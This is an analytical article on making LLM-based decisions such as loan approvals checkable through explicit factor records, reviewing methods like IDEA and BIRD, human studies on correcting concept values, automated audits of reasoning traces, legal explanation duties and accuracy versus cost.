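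Contesting a value is just as simple if the applicant has evidence. Once the bank accepts the deeds to the garage, the probability rises to 0.83. But both sides may accept that the garage is worth €4,000 and disagree about whether that is enough for a €5,000 loan, and a yes-or-no value doesn't record what the LLM counted as enough. The applicant also can't contest the omission of their fifteen years as a customer this way, because no factor covers it. They would have to persuade the bank to change its list of factors for everyone.

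Factor records are probably most useful for finding patterns. Suppose that loan officers review 500 refusals and find 50 mistakes, and that 35 of the 50 have a 0 for stable employment. Most of those 35 applicants are self-employed. The LLM seems to have read "stable employment" as "has an employer", so the bank can rewrite the factor's description and rerun every application from a self-employed person. With prose justifications, someone would have to read all 500 and notice the connection. But the officers also need to check the correct refusals. If 70% of those also have a 0 for stable employment, 35 out of 50 is no more than they should expect.

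### Changing how much a factor counts

A bank may accept every factor value and still think that its rule gives collateral too little weight. Weights in log-odds are hard to adjust by hand, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts for different applicants. He and colleagues therefore let users express their wishes through the average marginal effect (AME), the mean change in the outcome probability when one factor goes from 0 to 1:

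AME_k = (1 / 2^(N−1)) Σ [P(approve | f_k = 1, others) − P(approve | f_k = 0, others)]

The sum runs over every combination of the other N − 1 factors. For a small example, let f₁ be stable employment and f₂ sufficient collateral, and let the log-odds of approval be −1 + 1.5·f₁ + 1.0·f₂. The four possible applicants have these probabilities:

| | No collateral | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| No stable employment | 0.269 | 0.500 |
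| Stable employment | 0.622 | 0.818 |

Stable employment adds 0.353 without collateral and 0.318 with it, so its AME is about 0.34. Collateral adds 0.231 without stable employment and 0.196 with it, so its AME is about 0.21. A manager who doesn't know what log-odds are can understand that stable employment adds 34 percentage points on average and collateral adds 21.

The average counts every combination of factors equally, however many applicants have it. It can also be far from the effect for any one person. In the credit rule, stable employment has a published AME of 28 points. With the constant worked out above, the €5,000 applicant would lose 52 points without stable employment, while someone with a 0 on every factor would gain only 4 points from it. AMEs describe a bank's general policy, and a letter to an applicant shouldn't give them as the reason for that applicant's result.

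The published AMEs don't seem to come from this formula. In the credit rule, each AME is 0.156 times the factor's weight, but under the formula the interaction should raise the AMEs of employment and debt relative to those of the other two factors. The figures look more like the result of a common shortcut that multiplies every weight by one average slope. Both methods rank the factors the same way, but an auditor who applied the formula would get different numbers from the published ones.

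### Editing with a constraint

Suppose that the bank wants collateral to count as much as employment. IDEA's constrained adjustment searches for a new set of weights for which

AME₂ = ρ · AME₁

where ρ is the ratio that the user asks for, here 1. The average log-odds over all combinations of factors must stay the same. Among the rules that meet both conditions, the method looks for one that changes the AMEs of the remaining factors as little as possible. The bank can keep the old weights and restore them later.

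In the two-factor example, one solution gives both factors a weight of 1.25 and leaves the constant at −1. Both AMEs are then 0.27. The approval probability falls from 0.62 to 0.56 for an applicant with only stable employment and rises from 0.50 to 0.56 for an applicant with only collateral. If the bank approves everyone above 0.6, the first applicant loses the loan and the second still doesn't get one, so the number of approvals falls even though the average log-odds stays the same.

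Many different rules can also satisfy the conditions. Weights of 2.5 and a constant of −2.25 do so, with AMEs of 0.42, but they lower the probability for someone with neither factor from 0.27 to 0.10. A rule with four factors and all their pairwise interactions has eleven adjustable numbers, while the method sets targets for only four quantities: the average log-odds, the ratio, and the AMEs of the two remaining factors. A solver that starts from the old rule will probably find a new one close to it. Still, before adopting the change, the bank should run both rules on its past applications and check whose decisions would differ.

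He and colleagues compared these edits with written instructions to an LLM. They randomly picked a ratio ρ, from 1 to 5, for how much one factor should count relative to another, and measured the relative error, |ρ̂ − ρ| / ρ, where ρ̂ is the ratio that resulted. The prompted LLMs had errors between 0.63 and 0.95, while IDEA's error was 0.00. If a factor should count three times as much as another, an error of 0.63 means it counts either 1.1 or 4.9 times as much.

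IDEA's error rounds to 0.00 whenever the solver succeeds, because the solver has to bring AME₂ within 0.000001 of ρ · AME₁, as He and colleagues say in a note to their results. IDEA's score therefore follows from how the formula works, and only the LLMs' score is a finding, as in their exclusion experiment. IDEA's score doesn't show that the new ratio is a good one, or that changing the facts in a real application would move the result in that ratio.

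### When experts edit the rule

He et al. also compared the ranking of factors by AME with expert judgment. Three experts ranked the factors in 50 lists by importance without seeing IDEA's weights. They agreed well with each other (Kendall's W was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their shared ranking had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by AME, ranging from 0.71 for share prices to 0.94 for commonsense questions.

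This suggests that IDEA's rules usually look sensible to people who know the subject. It is weaker evidence that the weights are right, since the LLM and the experts may have learned the same conventional wisdom. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the weights, so a rule could rank collateral correctly and still give it three times the correct weight.

The experts then examined 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of its five datasets. They set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero and added missing factors. On average they wanted to change 18% of the factors. For comparison, He and colleagues gave equivalent feedback as written instructions to an LLM that reasoned step by step. The edits to IDEA fixed 38 of the 100 cases, while the instructions fixed 12. People therefore seem to have much more control over a formula than over a prompt. None of these fixes used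 the constrained adjustment, so the study doesn't show whether people can use AME ratios well.

More importantly, every decision in the sample was already known to be wrong, so the experts didn't have to find the errors and couldn't break a correct decision. When a question has only two possible answers, any edit that changes a wrong answer counts as a fix, whether or not the expert's reason was good.

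A bank applies the same rule to many applicants, so an edit that corrects one decision can reverse others that were right. IDEA classified 68.9% of the German loans correctly, which leaves 311 errors in 1,000 applications. If edits fixed 38% of those errors, the bank would gain 118 correct decisions. But if the same edits also reversed more than 17% of the 689 correct decisions, the bank would make more errors than before. A better study would give experts a mix of right and wrong decisions without telling them which were which, then count the errors found, the errors fixed and the correct decisions reversed.

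### Whether a visible rule helps people catch mistakes

An earlier set of experiments did test whether people notice a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could make a difference.

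People who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the error, corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't see them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result with new participants and with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

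The researchers think people were too busy reading the weights to notice the odd apartment, and two further experiments support this. In one, people estimated every price before learning there was a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

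The participants were laypeople, not professional valuers, and an experienced loan officer might be harder to distract. But the remedies take so little effort that a bank could adopt them anyway. Officers could write down their own judgement before they see the 0.67, and the system could flag applications with a rare combination of factor values. Keeping the rule short would also help, since people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting what the model would do.

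The apartment's features were recorded facts, so any mistake had to be in the weighting. In IDEA, the LLM may also have misread the application. Concept bottleneck models are closer to IDEA because a trained network supplies the concept values, which people can correct.

### Whether people correct the values

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting concepts improves predictions, but a program made their corrections using the true values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions with the help of a model that classified 70% of them correctly. The model displayed clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could change each value with a slider and watch the diagnosis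 update.

Seven of the twelve doctors made 93 changes in total, and 14 of them changed the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, which is no real difference in such a small group. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. A bank could have the same problem if officers corrected factor values that had little weight in the rule.

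Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 81.8% of the time on pictures where they changed nothing, and 65.6% of the time where they changed something. Furby and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sliders helped doctors trust the model only as much as it deserved. However, doctors probably used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

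They also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Participants played better when they saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, than when they saw only its advice. Being able to change the concepts brought no statistically significant further improvement.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 705 people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

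Bogani and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. The first had no help, the second saw the model's answer, the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could also switch those concepts on and off. Participants received no feedback on whether they were right.

| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
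| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts looks slightly better than showing the answer alone, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant in either study. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts judged it correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is the best evidence in these studies that seeing the factors helps people resist a bad decision, but the difference was only just significant and didn't recur with the birds.

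People used the switches more often on wrong concept values than on right ones, but they left most of the wrong values alone. They changed 22% of the wrong values for the emails and 33% for the birds, compared with 9% and 5% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did.

Participants who made at least one change were 86% accurate on the birds, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. They may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because excluding inactive participants made no such difference with the emails. But careful people may gain more when the concepts are easy to check, so the email result doesn't rule out this explanation.

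The advantage seems to have been largest when the model was wrong about a bird. The active participants were right about 65% of these birds, while people who saw only the answer must have been right about roughly 55%, judging from their other scores. By the same calculation, though, people without any help were right about roughly 69%, so even careful use of the concepts may not fully protect people from a wrong suggestion. (These comparisons are rough, and the study found no significant difference on these birds between people with and without help.)

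The bird concepts were visible, such as a striped chest, while the email concepts were vaguer, such as an "operational tone". Bogani and colleagues recommend using concepts that are easy to verify and decisions that users feel unsure about. This gives the bank another reason to prefer a factor like "permanent contract" to one like "low overall risk". It also suggests that the bank should require officers to confirm each value against the application, since many people who can check values won't do so.

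### Letting a program look for errors

People get tired and miss things, so it makes sense to automate any check that doesn't need judgement. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLM to write its reasoning in a form that a program can search. Each line looks like Python code and gives the name of a step, its inputs and its outputs. The step names, such as "get_data" or "evaluate_rule", come from a short list for each task. A computer can't run these lines, so the LLM still does each step itself.

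In the main test, the LLM calculated medical scores. It read a patient's notes and a set of rules, found the relevant measurements, and added up the points. A structured audit is a hand-written check on the resulting trace. For example, if the first step lists five rules, the trace should contain five steps that each evaluate a rule. An auditor can use such a check to find that the LLM skipped a rule, without having to read the notes.

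| Check on the rule-based scores | Traces that failed | Correct answers among failures | Correct answers among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for every rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| All the points add up | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

Failing either check is a useful warning, but more than half of the traces that passed still ended in a wrong answer. The check on the points would flag only about a quarter of all wrong answers. For example, it can't detect an error when the LLM takes the wrong blood pressure from the notes but adds everything up correctly.

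A check can also find errors that hardly matter. In a related task with formulas instead of rules, 49% of the traces contained an arithmetic mistake, but their final answers were right about as often as those of the other traces (84% against 83%). The test accepted answers within a margin, and many of the mistakes were probably small. A bank should therefore measure whether failing a check predicts bad decisions before it sends every failure to a loan officer.

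Writing these checks takes knowledge of the task. Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which a program can learn automatically. The program uses only the order of the step names in many traces, not whether the answers were correct, to estimate how probable each sequence is. When the simplest version of the audit was used to rank traces for the rule-based scores, the LLM's answers were right in 32% of the most unusual third and 57% of the most typical third. For the formulas, one version separated traces with 72% correct answers from traces with 97%.

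This works only if the usual way of reasoning is a good one. When Leng and colleagues applied typicality audits to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rule-based scores, the typical traces were less accurate than the unusual ones (33% against 47% in one version). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no reason to trust a typical trace. Having their own LLM answer again when its trace looked unusual also brought no clear gain over accepting its first answer.

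IDEA needs few structured audits of this kind because ordinary code applies the rule and can't skip a factor. Such audits would be more useful for DecisionFlow, where a program could have detected both the choice of the option with the lower total and the unequal weights for the two patients.

A typicality audit could help with any of these systems if it checked for unusual combinations of factor values instead of unusual steps. An applicant with an adequate income but no stable employment is fairly unusual, and the LLM may have misread one of these factors. Flagging such cases would also give loan officers the kind of warning that helped people notice the apartment with three bathrooms. But the applicant's circumstances may really be unusual, so a flag should lead to a closer reading of the application and never count against the applicant.

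### What the law asks of a reason

Lenders in some places must by law explain why they refuse credit, and a factor record looks well suited to this. In the United States, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

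Suppose a bank approves only applicants above 0.7 and refuses the €5,000 loan at 0.67. Collateral is the only unfavourable factor of the four, so the bank can give "insufficient collateral" as the reason. This reason is specific, and the bank can show that the rule would have approved the same applicant with collateral. If an applicant has several unfavourable factors, the bank can calculate how much each one lowered the result and report the one with the largest effect. This is less clear-cut when factors interact, because part of the reduction may come from two factors in combination.

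The same record could produce a misleading letter. If the application never mentioned property, the LLM may have filled in collateral as absent in most of its 50 completions. "Insufficient collateral" would then present a guess as a finding about the applicant. If the bank had said instead that it had no information about collateral, the applicant might have sent in the deeds. The reason would also be wrong if the LLM misread the form, or if something unrelated led it to assess a borderline case less favorably. The regulation requires the lender's actual reasons, and a correct calculation from a wrong value doesn't provide them. The factor record would also be the wrong source if a loan officer made the decision on other grounds and used the record only to write the letter.

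European law has slightly different requirements. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act takes effect in stages, so a bank has to check when this right begins to apply to its system.

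The four factor values and their effects could cover much of what an applicant needs to know about the main elements of the decision, but little about the AI's role in it. If a bank sent only the values and weights, the applicant might think that its staff had assessed the collateral and that the weights came from its lending records. An honest explanation would also have to include the LLM's part in both and whether a person checked the values before the bank refused the loan.

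## Accuracy and cost against asking the model directly

Feng et al. and He et al. claim that splitting a decision into factors makes it more accurate as well as easier to check. The evidence for greater accuracy is fairly good for ranking cases by strength, but weaker for choosing the right answer. A bank might expect a factor record to make its decisions worse because the rule ignores whatever the factors leave out.

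### Ranking cases by strength

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD's probabilities on 350 pairs of case descriptions from COMMON2SENSE, a test that Qiu and colleagues later expanded for ANCHOR. The task is to decide which description in a pair favours the outcome more strongly, or whether both favour it equally. Seven people in a pilot couldn't agree on a probability for each description, so the final test used comparisons. The researchers started with 450 pairs and dropped those on which people disagreed too much.

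Most of the methods see one description at a time and give each a probability, which then decides the answer:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.289 |
| Llama-3.1, asked directly | 0.303 |
| Llama-3.1, chain of thought | 0.309 |
| Llama-3.1, share of BIRD's factors that favour the outcome | 0.532 |
| GPT-4, shown both descriptions at once | 0.540 |
| BIRD with Llama-3.1, before fitting | 0.568 |
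| BIRD with Llama-3.1 | 0.588 |

This F1 score equals the share of pairs judged correctly, so GPT-4 with chain of thought did worse than random guessing among the three answers (0.333). This is probably because it often gave both descriptions the same round percentage, such as 90%. Such ties count as "equal", which is the right answer for only 12.3% of the pairs. Never answering "equal" and tossing a coin between the two descriptions would score 0.44. GPT-4 did much better when it saw both descriptions together, so it could often tell which was stronger but didn't express the difference in separate percentages.

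Tied scores matter much more to a bank that has to rank 500 applicants because it can lend to only 100 than to a bank that approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

Most of BIRD's advantage comes from using factors at all. Simply counting the favourable factors, as Burgess did with parolees, scores 0.532. Fitting the probabilities to the LLM's ratings adds only 0.02 to BIRD's score with its starting values.

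Two other teams have rerun BIRD to compare it with their own systems. Qiu and colleagues got 0.470 with Qwen2.5-72B by asking the LLM directly for a probability. That is between the two BIRD scores given earlier, 0.421 with its "unknown" answers included and 0.526 without them.

With Qwen-3-32B, He and colleagues got 0.387 by asking the model directly, 0.521 with BIRD and 0.693 with IDEA. GPT-5.2 with chain of thought scored 0.402. These scores give equal weight to each of the three possible answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table. Averaged the same way, BIRD's original result with Llama-3.1 would be 0.540, close to the 0.521 in He and colleagues' rerun.

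IDEA still led this test when He and colleagues removed any one of its components, scoring at least 0.617. Its score on the "equal" pairs is harder to interpret because the paper's description of the test doesn't give the margin within which two probabilities count as equal. The score depends on that margin, since averages over 50 random completions will rarely be identical for two cases.

### Choosing the right answer

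To make a decision, BIRD picks the outcome with the higher probability. Feng and colleagues compared its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting on three datasets:

| Dataset | Llama-2, BIRD | Llama-2, chain of thought | Llama-3.1, BIRD | Llama-3.1, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY | 73.9% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| PLASMA | 74.0% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| COMMON2SENSE | 89.0% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

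BIRD was ahead on all three datasets with Llama-3.1 but behind on two with Llama-2. These figures leave out cases where BIRD matched no factor. If chain-of-thought prompting handled those cases, the improvement with Llama-3.1 would shrink to a little over one percentage point on each dataset. On TODAY, BIRD's lead is about 11 cases out of 660, which could easily be chance.

Chain of thought may also be the wrong method to compare BIRD with. He and colleagues found that all three of their Qwen-3 models were more accurate when they gave a probability without reasoning first. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets:

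| Method | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 69.3% | 69.2% | 67.7% |
| Asked directly | 71.4% | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| BIRD | 68.6% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| IDEA | 71.6% | 73.2% | 78.6% |

BIRD usually beats chain of thought here too, but it is two or three points less accurate than asking the model directly. A bank that chose BIRD would give up some accuracy to get a record of the factors.

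The other rerun gave mixed results. Qiu and colleagues used chain of thought whenever BIRD returned "unknown". With Qwen2.5-72B, this combination got 75.4% right on TODAY, compared with 71.3% for the best direct method, but on PLASMA it got 71.8%, compared with 74.5% for the best direct method. It also did worse than the best direct method on four sets of fact-checking questions. ANCHOR beat every direct method that used the same LLM, but its lead on the fact-checking questions was at most about two points, and each set had only 100 questions.

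The size of the LLM can affect accuracy more than the method does. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 85.0% on PLASMA with chain of thought, while ANCHOR with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.4%. On TODAY, ANCHOR scored slightly higher, with 81.7% against 80.3%.

The form of the question can matter even more. Qwen2.5-72B got 71.3% on TODAY and 74.5% on PLASMA when it reasoned and then picked an outcome, but only 59.3% and 56.5% when it had to finish with a probability. The chain-of-thought prompts in the tests by He and colleagues all ask for a probability, so their results may underestimate how well the same LLMs would do if they could reason and then pick an outcome.

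### Where IDEA's gain comes from

IDEA improves on asking directly by 5.4 points with the largest Qwen model, 1.5 with the middle one and 0.2 with the smallest. Stronger LLMs may benefit more from the method, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which averaged 77.9%, slightly below the 78.6% that IDEA reached with a much smaller LLM. They conclude that decision-making is limited mainly by how well people can access an LLM's knowledge rather than by the LLM's capacity. But they used GPT-5.2 only with chain of thought, which was the weaker method for every Qwen model. With the same type of prompt, GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than Qwen-3-32B, so capacity matters too. They didn't run IDEA on GPT-5.2, and newer models have appeared since, so it is uncertain whether the best current LLMs would benefit from IDEA.

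The IDEA paper tests which parts of the method matter by removing one at a time. Average accuracy with Qwen-3-32B fell to 71.0% without interactions, and to 71.8% with either fixed numbers for the verbal probabilities or random values for missing factors. All three versions were less accurate than asking the LLM directly, so IDEA improves accuracy only when all the parts are present.

The pattern is strongest for share prices, which account for about two-fifths of IDEA's average gain. IDEA got 69.3% of these predictions right, compared with 58.8% for asking the model directly. The three reduced versions got between 51.6% and 55.3%, not much better than a coin toss.

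Learning the numbers instead of fixing them raises accuracy on share prices by 17.7 points, and it's hard to see why the gain is so large. The verdict depends only on whether the final probability is above or below 50%. Learning the numbers keeps the phrases in the same order, and IDEA penalises predictions that end up on the wrong side of 50%. There may be a good explanation, but a bank should want another team to reproduce this result before relying on it.

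The share-price dataset was also published in 2022, well before Qwen-3, so the LLM may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in DeFine by testing on later earnings calls.

COMMON2SENSE and PLASMA have a different limitation. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the case descriptions to support the correct answer, so the evidence in each case should mostly favor that answer. Real loan applications often mix good and bad signs that the bank has to weigh against each other.

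### The German loans

The German loan data are the closest of the five datasets to the bank's problem. IDEA got 68.9% of these cases right. He and colleagues list 50% for random guessing, but someone who called every loan good would be right 70% of the time, more often than IDEA, GPT-5.2 or any other method in the comparison. The 70% figure comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, in which 700 of the 1,000 loans are good.

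IDEA may still be useful despite this, because calling every loan good doesn't help a bank choose between applicants. But accuracy is a poor measure here. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the UCI Machine Learning Repository version used to test IDEA, says that users need to account for the costs of different errors, with a cost of 5 for mistaking a bad borrower for a good one and 1 for the opposite mistake. On this scale, approving everyone costs 300 × 5 = 1,500, while refusing everyone costs 700.

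IDEA's 68.9% corresponds to 311 errors. If x of these are bad borrowers whom it classed as good, the total cost is

5x + (311 − x) = 311 + 4x

which is below 700 only if x is at most 97. IDEA would therefore have to catch more than two-thirds of the 300 bad borrowers to do better than a bank that never lends. He and colleagues don't report how its errors divide, so nobody can tell from the accuracy figure whether it does.

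The costs also change how likely repayment must be before the bank should lend. If p is the probability that the borrower will repay, lending has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected cost of p. Lending is better only when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If 0.67 were a reliable probability of repayment, the bank should refuse the €5,000 loan.

The outcome in these data is repayment. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the cases as actual credits and the label as whether the borrower kept to the contract, so everyone in the data had already received a loan. He et al. present the €5,000 applicant as someone the bank approved, but the data can't show whom a bank would have refused. The data also give amounts in German marks and don't record how long someone has been a customer, so the €5,000 application seems to be at least partly an illustration rather than a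 record from the data.

The older version also has serious errors in its code descriptions. For example, it lists single men and married women under different codes, but the corrected version shows that they share one, so that code doesn't reveal a borrower's sex. A statistical model can still learn from a wrongly described code because it only uses the code, while an LLM relies on the description and could draw the wrong conclusion. The errors don't clearly favour IDEA or asking the LLM directly, but they make both accuracy figures less reliable.

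The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample was deliberately drawn to include a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had. Even a perfect measurement on these data would be weak evidence of how many mistakes IDEA would make with a bank's applicants today.

### What a readable rule costs

Comparing IDEA with a direct question changes everything at once: the factors, the way the system fills in missing information, and the rule. When He and colleagues swapped in the small neural network mentioned earlier, they changed only the rule. The network had one hidden layer of 16 units, used the same factors and learned from the same ratings by Qwen-3-8B:

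| Dataset | Readable formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| German loans | 60.3% | 61.1% |
| PLASMA | 80.2% | 81.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and they average 0.7 points. A bank that already has the factor values would therefore lose almost no accuracy by using a formula that people can read. This fits Rudin's argument for readable models.

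The network was unlikely to do better, though, because it learned from at most 256 ratings of yes-or-no combinations and couldn't recover information that the factors had already discarded. Most of the potential loss comes earlier, when the LLM reduces a whole application to a few values. The comparison with asking the same LLM directly includes that step, and IDEA was still 1.5 points more accurate on average, so any loss from the reduction was smaller than the gain from the rest of the method.

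### Queries and seconds

The difference in computation is much clearer. For six factors, IDEA needs about 20 queries to the LLM to write the list and 64 to rate every combination, so about 84 before it can judge a case. Each case then takes 56 more queries, six to read the factors and 50 to fill in missing values, while asking the model directly takes one.

He and colleagues measured the time per case with Qwen-3-8B, running the queries one after another:

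| Method | Seconds per case | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.8 | 71.7% |
| Chain of thought | 2.1 | 69.2% |
| IDEA with 20 completions | 8.2 | 72.4% |
| IDEA with 50 completions | 18.4 | 73.2% |

Running queries in parallel reduces the 18.4 seconds to about 5, a delay that hardly matters for a loan that takes days to approve. When speed is important, the paper recommends 20 completions. This keeps only 0.7 points of the 1.5-point accuracy gain over asking the model directly, although the paper says it keeps most of the improvement.

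If a bank uses the same factors for a thousand applications, the 84 set-up queries add less than 0.1 queries per application. The overhead per case is larger when each question needs its own list of factors. PLASMA has only about four cases per scenario, so the set-up adds roughly 20 queries per case.

The same paper's comparison of query counts lists no set-up queries for BIRD, although BIRD has the LLM write the factors, judge which outcome each value supports, and then rate 128 combinations for each scenario, twice as many as IDEA needs for six factors. The comparison also counts one query per factor for each case, although BIRD takes the majority of three answers and then checks them. BIRD still needs less computation than IDEA for each new case because it doesn't generate completions. On COMMON2SENSE, Qiu and colleagues found that ANCHOR needed 37% as many LLM calls as BIRD and took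 74% of the time.

A bank that cared only about accuracy could use the same computation in other ways. IDEA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 73.2% accuracy, the same as asking the 32-billion-parameter model directly. If a query to the smaller model takes about a quarter as much computation, IDEA's 56 queries take as much as 14 queries to the larger model, while asking the larger model directly takes only one. The bank could also ask the same LLM 56 times and take the majority answer, but the direct method had only three tries in these tests.

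Another way to save money is to train a small model on BIRD's probabilities. Feng and colleagues did this with T5-large, an older and much smaller language model. It averaged 68.9% on four tests, compared with 67.9% when trained on the plain answers. But the small model produces no factor values, so the bank would lose the record it adopted BIRD to get.

IDEA uses most of its queries to guess what the application leaves out. If the bank's form covers every factor and the answers are clear, IDEA needs no completions and only six queries. Adding one question about collateral to the form could therefore save the bank 50 queries, and the decision would be based on the applicant's answer instead of the LLM's guess.
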